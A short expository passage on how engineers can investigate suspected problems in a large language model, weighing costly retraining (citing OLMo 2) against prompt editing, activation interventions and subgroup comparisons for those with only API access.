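Retraining a large language model to test every suspicion may take too much compute, since each test can require a full training run, as in the OLMo 2 case. More effort should then go into ruling out weak suspicions before retraining, by editing prompts and intervening on activations. An engineer who can access the model only through a supplier's interface can still edit inputs and compare subgroups, but has to ask the supplier to examine the training data.
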